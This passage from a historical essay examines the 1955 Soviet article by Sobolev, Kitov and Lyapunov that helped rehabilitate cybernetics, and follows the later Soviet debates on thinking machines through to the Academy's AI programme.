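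Korolyuk may have made the victory sound too quick. He was writing in 2008, more than fifty years after the meeting, and had reason to be grateful to Kitov, who had worked closely with his colleagues in Kiev and examined their dissertations. Kitov also remembered the response to the talks and publications as positive everywhere. But Moscow University's journal called cybernetics a pseudoscience again in its first issue of 1955, and Marchuk recalls that the critics still had a noticeable number of supporters.

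### Why Sobolev's name counted

The byline of the 1955 article lists Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov, in that order. Sobolev would come last in the Russian alphabet, but the other two are in alphabetical order, which suggests that the three men put the most senior author first and did not rank the others. The Czech translation keeps the same order and gives only Sobolev a title, "Akademik". The order therefore reflects his rank and is weak evidence of who did the writing.

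Sobolev's authority came from more than his rank. He was deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy, a post he had held since 1943 according to Peters, and had been a Party member since 1940. From 1952 to 1959 he also held the chair of computational mathematics at Moscow University. Most of the journal's readers would have known him as an academician and professor. His weapons work was secret, but senior officials could have known about it.

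Gerovitch describes Sobolev as a major patron of early Soviet computers. As the calculations for nuclear weapons grew, Sobolev rented machine time wherever he could find it, obtained scarce parts for new machines and ordered others. His institute also built a small digital computer, which began operating in November 1953.

Sobolev also helped with the M-1, one of the first Soviet digital computers. The engineer Isaak Bruk and a team of nine designers and technicians built it at the Energy Institute, and one member remembered the project as "semi-legal" and almost a private hobby of Bruk's. The team urgently needed vacuum tubes, which were extremely scarce, and Sobolev got them by using his power to demand almost any supplies for the atomic project. In 1952 and 1953, mathematicians from his institute became the machine's first users.

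This arrangement shows that Sobolev could get things done for people who had little official support. It does not show that he cared about cybernetics, because both sides gained from it. The M-1 came from the same institute that discussed Lyapunov's talk in 1954, so some of the engineers in the audience had reason to think well of Sobolev, though there is no evidence that he arranged the talk.

At Moscow University, Sobolev headed the computation centre and sponsored an original computer that worked in ternary arithmetic, with three values for each digit instead of two. Because the centre opened only in 1955, this project is better evidence of his interest in unusual machines than of the reputation he had when Kitov and Lyapunov came to his dacha.

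Sobolev's link with nuclear weapons probably protected the article more than any of this, because an official who called it unpatriotic would have been accusing one of the men who had built the bomb. Soviet physicists had used the same kind of protection in 1949, when they reportedly stopped an ideological campaign against relativity and quantum mechanics by pointing out that the bomb depended on both. The case for cybernetics was weaker, since Sobolev's institute needed computers but could use them without comparing them to brains.

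### Could a borrowed name be decisive?

Even if Sobolev wrote none of the article, it might not have appeared without his signature. Kitov and Lyapunov evidently thought they needed him, because they went to see him before they approached the journal. The editors' mildness is also easier to understand if the article already had an academician's name on it.

Sobolev's name was not enough to get the article published. In Kitov's account, Sobolev had already agreed to sign when the editors asked the Party for permission, but officials still wanted public talks before they would give it. Kitov did not mention Sobolev taking part in either meeting. The article also had political support from the Party philosopher Ernest Kolman, whose own defence of cybernetics appeared in the same issue. Peters regards Kolman's support as the strongest sign that the position was politically safe.

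Sobolev would have been hard to replace. Lebedev and Keldysh had similar standing in computing, but they had rejected the man–machine analogy. Berg was the most plausible alternative. He was an academician, became deputy minister of defence in 1953, and later signed articles with Kitov and Lyapunov. With Berg's help, the article might have appeared without Sobolev, though perhaps later.

Sobolev's signature was therefore probably important to publication, but the evidence does not show that it was essential. According to Kitov, Sobolev read the draft before he agreed to sign it, so he did a little more than lend his name. Unlike "Materialist", he used his own name, and critics could have held him responsible for every sentence, including those that Kitov and Lyapunov had written.

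## What historians say the article changed

Historians credit the 1955 article with making cybernetics a subject that Soviet scientists could defend in print, but not with persuading anyone that machines can think. It was unlikely to do that, since it said a machine would never equal the brain. Gerovitch and Peters both write mainly about how cybernetics became respectable, but they explain it differently.

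### Newspeak and cyberspeak

Gerovitch uses "newspeak" for the ideologically loaded official language of late Stalinist science. Terms such as "formalism" had no fixed meaning, so critics could use them against both mathematicians and linguists. He uses "cyberspeak" for the language of information, feedback and control that reformers set against newspeak. In his account, followers of cybernetics regarded cyberspeak as a language of objectivity and truth, and computer simulation as a universal way to solve problems. They used both to challenge the existing order in science, economics and politics.

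The challenge did not last. By the early 1960s the authorities were praising cybernetics as a science in the service of communism, and Gerovitch argues that by the end of the decade it had become a shallow fashion. The two languages had blended into what he calls "CyberNewspeak", the language of the "scientific management of society".

The 1955 article comes at the start of this story and uses both languages. Its last page is in newspeak and refers to reactionary philosophers and bourgeois class interests. But the article also refers freely to a machine's "memory" and to "information", words that computer specialists had been replacing with "storage" and "data" only a few years earlier.

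Sobolev and his colleagues also went further than de-ideologization required. In the Czech version, they call the idea of modelling the nervous system electronically "deeply materialist" and say that the results can only confirm the materialist view of the world. They could have defended the mathematics as neutral and left philosophy alone. Their argument helped to get cybernetics accepted, but it also made the later merger easier, because officials could use a science whose defenders said it confirmed official doctrine.

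### Kolman and the normal patterns of Soviet science

Peters divides the recovery of cybernetics into public rehabilitation, from 1955 to 1959, and open promotion, from 1959 to 1964. He dates the start of the rehabilitation to two articles in the same issue of *Voprosy filosofii*, one by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov and one by Ernest Kolman, "What Is Cybernetics?"

Kolman was an unlikely ally. He had long attacked mathematicians on ideological grounds and had defended Lysenko, and some of his victims called him the "dark angel". He had also spent time in a labour camp after the war for departing from the Party's interpretation of Marxism. Peters describes how Kolman's article traced cybernetics from the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull and Blaise Pascal to the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. Peters finds this history close to outlandish, but it was useful because critics would find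 it harder to dismiss a science with Russian ancestors as an American invention.

In a lecture at Moscow University in 1954, Kolman had already offered a more practical argument. Western countries were paying for institutes, congresses and journals on cybernetics, and he thought it a mistake to assume that "our enemies are busy with nonsensical things". If they only wanted to discredit Pavlov, he argued, they had cheaper ways to do it. Sobolev and his coauthors made a stranger version of this argument in the 1955 article. They wrote that they could not rule out that people in the West had promoted the reactionary interpretation of cybernetics on purpose, to mislead Soviet scientists and hold the field back. Peters doubts that they believed it.

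Both arguments cast suspicion on the critics without showing that cybernetics was correct. They are good evidence for Peters's main thesis that the recovery of cybernetics followed the usual patterns of Soviet science. The defenders used the same kind of accusation as the attackers, found political allies and then built institutions. Cybernetics later grew to cover most of the scientific mainstream, and declined along with the Soviet system.

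Peters calls this a confirmation of the "null historical hypothesis". His thesis is weak because a pattern of denunciation, defence, growth and decline is so general that few outcomes could contradict it. It also does little to explain why Soviet scientists wanted cybernetics, which Gerovitch's account of a reform movement does explain.

### How well Peters reads the article

Peters writes that the early Soviet cyberneticians "made notably less of the field as an applied science" than Wiener did. The article does not support this, since its whole third part is about practical uses, including machine translation, automatic programming, the design of switching circuits, fully automated factories, and the planning and control of rail and air traffic.

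The article also describes a new kind of automatic control. Older automatic devices follow fixed rules under conditions known in advance. A computer could instead take in the present state of a system, estimate how outside conditions will change, and work out what would happen under different ways of controlling it. It would then choose the best one by some criterion, such as the shortest time. The authors say such devices have great economic and military importance.

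Peters also says that the article's basic comparison is the computer rather than Wiener's servomechanism, a device that corrects its own errors by feedback. This is right for the second part, on computers and the nervous system. But the first part explains automatic control through a regulator and the object it controls, joined in a closed loop, and includes a diagram of them. The third part treats the computer as a more flexible regulator. The article does give computers more room than Wiener did, as Peters says, but it also keeps the older model.

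Peters's claim that the article relied almost exclusively on Wiener's book is also too strong. The mathematics of information comes from Shannon and the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin, and the article cites both. Peters mentions the debt to Shannon on the same page. These points weaken his picture of a mainly theoretical science that only later found practical uses, but they don't affect his argument that the article began the rehabilitation.

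### Other causes

Stalin's death in March 1953 best explains why cybernetics became acceptable in 1955 rather than 1951. Military demand cannot explain the timing by itself, because the armed forces had wanted computers since before the campaign against cybernetics. But it mattered once the political risk had fallen, because officers and weapons scientists could then defend the subject openly.

The change had also begun before the article made it public. Peters finds the first sign in Warsaw, where a philosophy journal printed six serious "Dialogues on Cybernetics" in 1954. Kolman, Kitov and Lyapunov were all lecturing in Moscow that year. The article still came early, about six months before Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes at the Party congress of February 1956.

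At the same congress, Khrushchev called for the automation of whole factory departments and for "fully automatic plants". His speech came the year after the article, so it could not have prompted it, and the passage that Peters quotes does not mention cybernetics. But the speech did give the article's claims about productivity a place in official policy. Soviet leaders had wanted computers without Wiener's influence, however, and could have wanted automatic factories without it too.

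Aksel Berg did more than the article to turn permission for cybernetics into jobs and money. In 1959 he founded the Council on Cybernetics at the Academy of Sciences, and by 1967 its sections covered subjects including chemistry, psychology, transport and justice. Peters attributes the council to the combined efforts of Sobolev, Lyapunov, Kitov and Kolman, with the support of Kolmogorov and Berg. That seems fair, but an article in a philosophy journal could not have led to such a body without a senior administrator like Berg.

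By the 1961 Party congress, Khrushchev was demanding wider use of cybernetics in production, planning and accounting. The new Party programme made the subject much safer than the 1955 article had. It is also the best evidence for Gerovitch's view that cybernetics lost its critical edge, because the state now promoted the language reformers had used against the state.

The 1955 article ended the critics' monopoly in print, but the attacks continued. Peters says that the campaign went on in the popular and scholarly press "more or less unabated through the 1950s", though "unabated" may be too strong. By 1958 Sobolev and Lyapunov described the press's hostile criticism as belonging to the early days of cybernetics, although they still felt the need to answer the charge that the subject was mechanistic.

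### Sobolev and Lyapunov in 1958

Sobolev and Lyapunov answered that charge in "Cybernetics and Natural Science", an article in *Voprosy filosofii*. Peters names Kitov as a third author, but the Czech translation, Sobolev and Lyapunov (1959), *Kybernetika a přírodověda*, lists only two, both on its title page and in its reference to the Russian original. This means that Kitov, who had probably drafted the first article, did not join Sobolev in defending cybernetics again.

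The 1958 article no longer says "never". It rejects equating consciousness with the work of a machine, but also says that nobody can at present draw a sharp line between mental work that machines can do and mental work that only people can do. It describes exploring what machines can do as much more useful than setting limits without good reason, and leaves open whether the brain differs from a machine in principle or is only more powerful.

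They explain their position with a comparison from geometry. Any point on an endless line lies within some segment that starts at zero, but no segment includes the whole line. In the same way, they say, a machine can take over any particular act of thought, but people could hardly build one machine to take over them all. Even if every act can be performed by some machine, it doesn't follow that a single machine can perform every act.

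This reasoning is valid and makes better sense of the 1955 forecast of endless progress without equality. But the comparison assumes that each machine has a fixed range. The same article describes universal computers, which can process widely varied kinds of information given the right program. If every act of thought has a program, one such computer with enough memory could perform each act in turn, and the real limit would be finding the programs.

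The authors had also changed their position on randomness since 1955. They describe the homeostat, a machine built by the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, which is designed to stay stable when disturbed. If it fails, it rewires its controls at random and tries again, and it may settle on an arrangement its designer never foresaw. The 1955 article had said that computers could have no randomness in their connections. The homeostat was not a digital computer, but it showed that engineers could build randomness into a machine and make use of it.

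Another example is an American system for running a blast furnace. Engineers gave the computer control programs with some of the numbers missing. It filled them in by observing an experienced crew, and after a few months it ran the furnace without the crew. The authors thought that such a machine might learn from several crews and develop better methods than any of them. In 1955 they had attributed a machine's abilities to information that people put in, but this computer collected part of its information by observation.

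In the 1958 article, Sobolev and Lyapunov also used the language of information against Lysenko's biology. Lysenko's followers believed that organisms could pass on characteristics acquired during life. Sobolev and Lyapunov replied that this would need a flow of information from the body to the germ cells, that nobody knew of one, and that no supporter of the theory had even tried to find it. Classical genetics, by contrast, fitted the evidence that nucleic acids carry hereditary information. The argument is bolder than anything in the 1955 article and, because Lysenko was still powerful in 1958, a clear case of what Gerovitch means by cyberspeak challenging newspeak.

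How much of this was Sobolev's own is again uncertain. The interest in genetics and the structure of algorithms is typical of Lyapunov. But the position Sobolev signed goes further than the one he had signed three years earlier, and Peters notes that he repeatedly defended cybernetics in public in the late 1950s. Peters does not quote him on thinking machines in the early 1960s, when the dispute was liveliest.

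### Kolmogorov and the objectors

Andrei Kolmogorov was at the centre of that dispute. He gave a lecture called "Automata and Life" at Moscow University on 6 April 1961. In *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky*, a Czech survey of the debate, Tondl (1963) reports that the lecture met with both great sympathy and strong opposition. Kolmogorov had once been sceptical about cybernetics himself.

Kolmogorov defined life and thought by what a system does, not what it is made of. He argued that if a material system could discuss the problems of modern science intelligently, people would have to accept that it was thinking. Artificial thinking beings were therefore possible in principle. His test resembles Turing's, and his conclusion goes well beyond the 1955 article and somewhat beyond the 1958 one.

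Some opponents relied on a result in mathematical logic that every sufficiently rich formal system contains meaningful questions it cannot answer. They concluded that only people could answer such questions. Kolmogorov replied that this would make people infinitely complex beings with an endless store of truths, and joked that humanity would have to settle the stars to carry out the calculations. Tondl agreed that people cannot solve algorithmically unsolvable problems either.

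The same reply weakens the comparison with an endless line. One person has a limited life and a limited number of thoughts, so the line can only represent the thinking of humanity as a whole. Tondl cites Friedrich Engels, who held that human thought is unlimited only if humanity develops without end. A machine might therefore equal any one person and still fall short of humanity's thinking as a whole.

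Ivan Artobolevsky and Aron Kobrinsky, two specialists in machines, objected in another way. They accepted that automata would solve more and more mental tasks, but thought they would do so in their own way and become less like people as they improved. Tondl draws a parallel with the history of tools, in which a stone hammer imitated a clenched fist, while an automated rolling mill does the work far better and looks nothing like a hand. This is a good argument against expecting machines to copy human thought, but it doesn't show any limit to what they can achieve.

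The engineer and science fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov made a more radical objection in his 1961 story "Game". In the story, 1,400 young mathematicians gather in a stadium and pass one another zeros and ones according to fixed rules. After a few hours they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, a language none of them knows. Dneprov concluded that even a perfect imitation of thinking is not thinking. Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023), compares the story with the American philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. A simple reply to Dneprov is that no single neuron understands Portuguese either, so the mathematicians' ignorance of the language does not prove that the system they form cannot understand it.

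The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov thought the debate had started from the wrong question. In 1966 he argued that intelligence comes from the shared activity of many generations, so no one could find it in a single brain, let alone a single machine. The 1955 article had attributed the difference to the number and arrangement of neurons, so his objection would apply to it as much as to Kolmogorov's position.

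Physiologists' objections held up less well. The French physiologist Kossa wrote in 1955 that machines could not learn or go beyond limits set in advance. By 1968 even cautious Soviet writers considered most of his claims groundless. Among them were Berg, Kolman and Pekelis (1968), who still insisted in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* that machines do mental work only because people have designed and programmed them for it, even when the machines write programs themselves. They also thought it meaningless to speak of intelligence outside society.

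Berg and Kolman had done as much as anyone to make cybernetics respectable, yet thirteen years after the 1955 article they still shared its view that machines were instruments. Even leaders of the field could support cybernetics without believing that machines could think.

### From thinking machines to control

The same separation continued in Soviet research on artificial intelligence (AI). Kirtchik studies the programme that the Academy of Sciences ran under that name in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1986 its chief organiser, Germogen Pospelov, asked the Academy to support the field while telling it that AI "in the literal sense of the word does not exist and will not exist". He and his colleagues wanted machines that would help people manage large organisations.

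Their leading theorist was a different Pospelov, Dmitry. His "situational management" dealt with systems such as ports and cities, which are too complex to describe completely and include people who make their own decisions. He rejected the model behind the General Problem Solver, an American program that searched for a route through a maze of given options. He argued that in real life nobody supplies the maze, so a machine must first build its own model of the situation. His models used everyday expressions such as "very far" and "quite close", because managers usually reason in these terms rather than in exact measurements.

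Kirtchik finds two arguments against thinking machines throughout Soviet writing: that machines calculate but do not create, and that human thought is social. Both orthodox philosophers and scientists who favoured cybernetics used these arguments, so Kirtchik does not attribute them to ideological pressure alone. Gerovitch had traced the difference between Soviet and American AI to culture, arguing that Americans saw thought as free choice and Russians saw it as creativity. Kirtchik considers this misleading, because Soviet authors contrasted creativity with mechanism, not with choice.

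The 1955 article shares the first argument and treats computers as tools. It also describes thought as a form of control and recommends using computers to run railways. Dmitry Pospelov later drew on a psychologist's studies of railway dispatchers. But the article does not use the second argument, that thought is social, which Kirtchik considers the more substantial of the two. That argument is closer to the views of Ilyenkov and of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who before the war had described children's development as a social process.

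Kirtchik's study does not mention Sobolev or the 1955 article. It traces the programme to the cybernetics debates as a whole, dialectical materialism and control theory. *Les vues soviétiques de l'intelligence artificielle*, Kirtchik's 2025 conference paper, dates those debates from the end of the 1950s, after the article appeared. The institutional link was also to cybernetics as a whole, since the Academy set up one of its first AI groups in 1974 as a section of the council that Berg had founded.

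One personal link to the 1955 article is Modest Gaaze-Rapoport. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov thanked him for his comments on it, and in 1987 he and Dmitry Pospelov published a book together, *From Amoeba to Robot*. He could have carried ideas from one group to the other, but by then those ideas were common throughout Soviet cybernetics, so he could have learned them from many other people.
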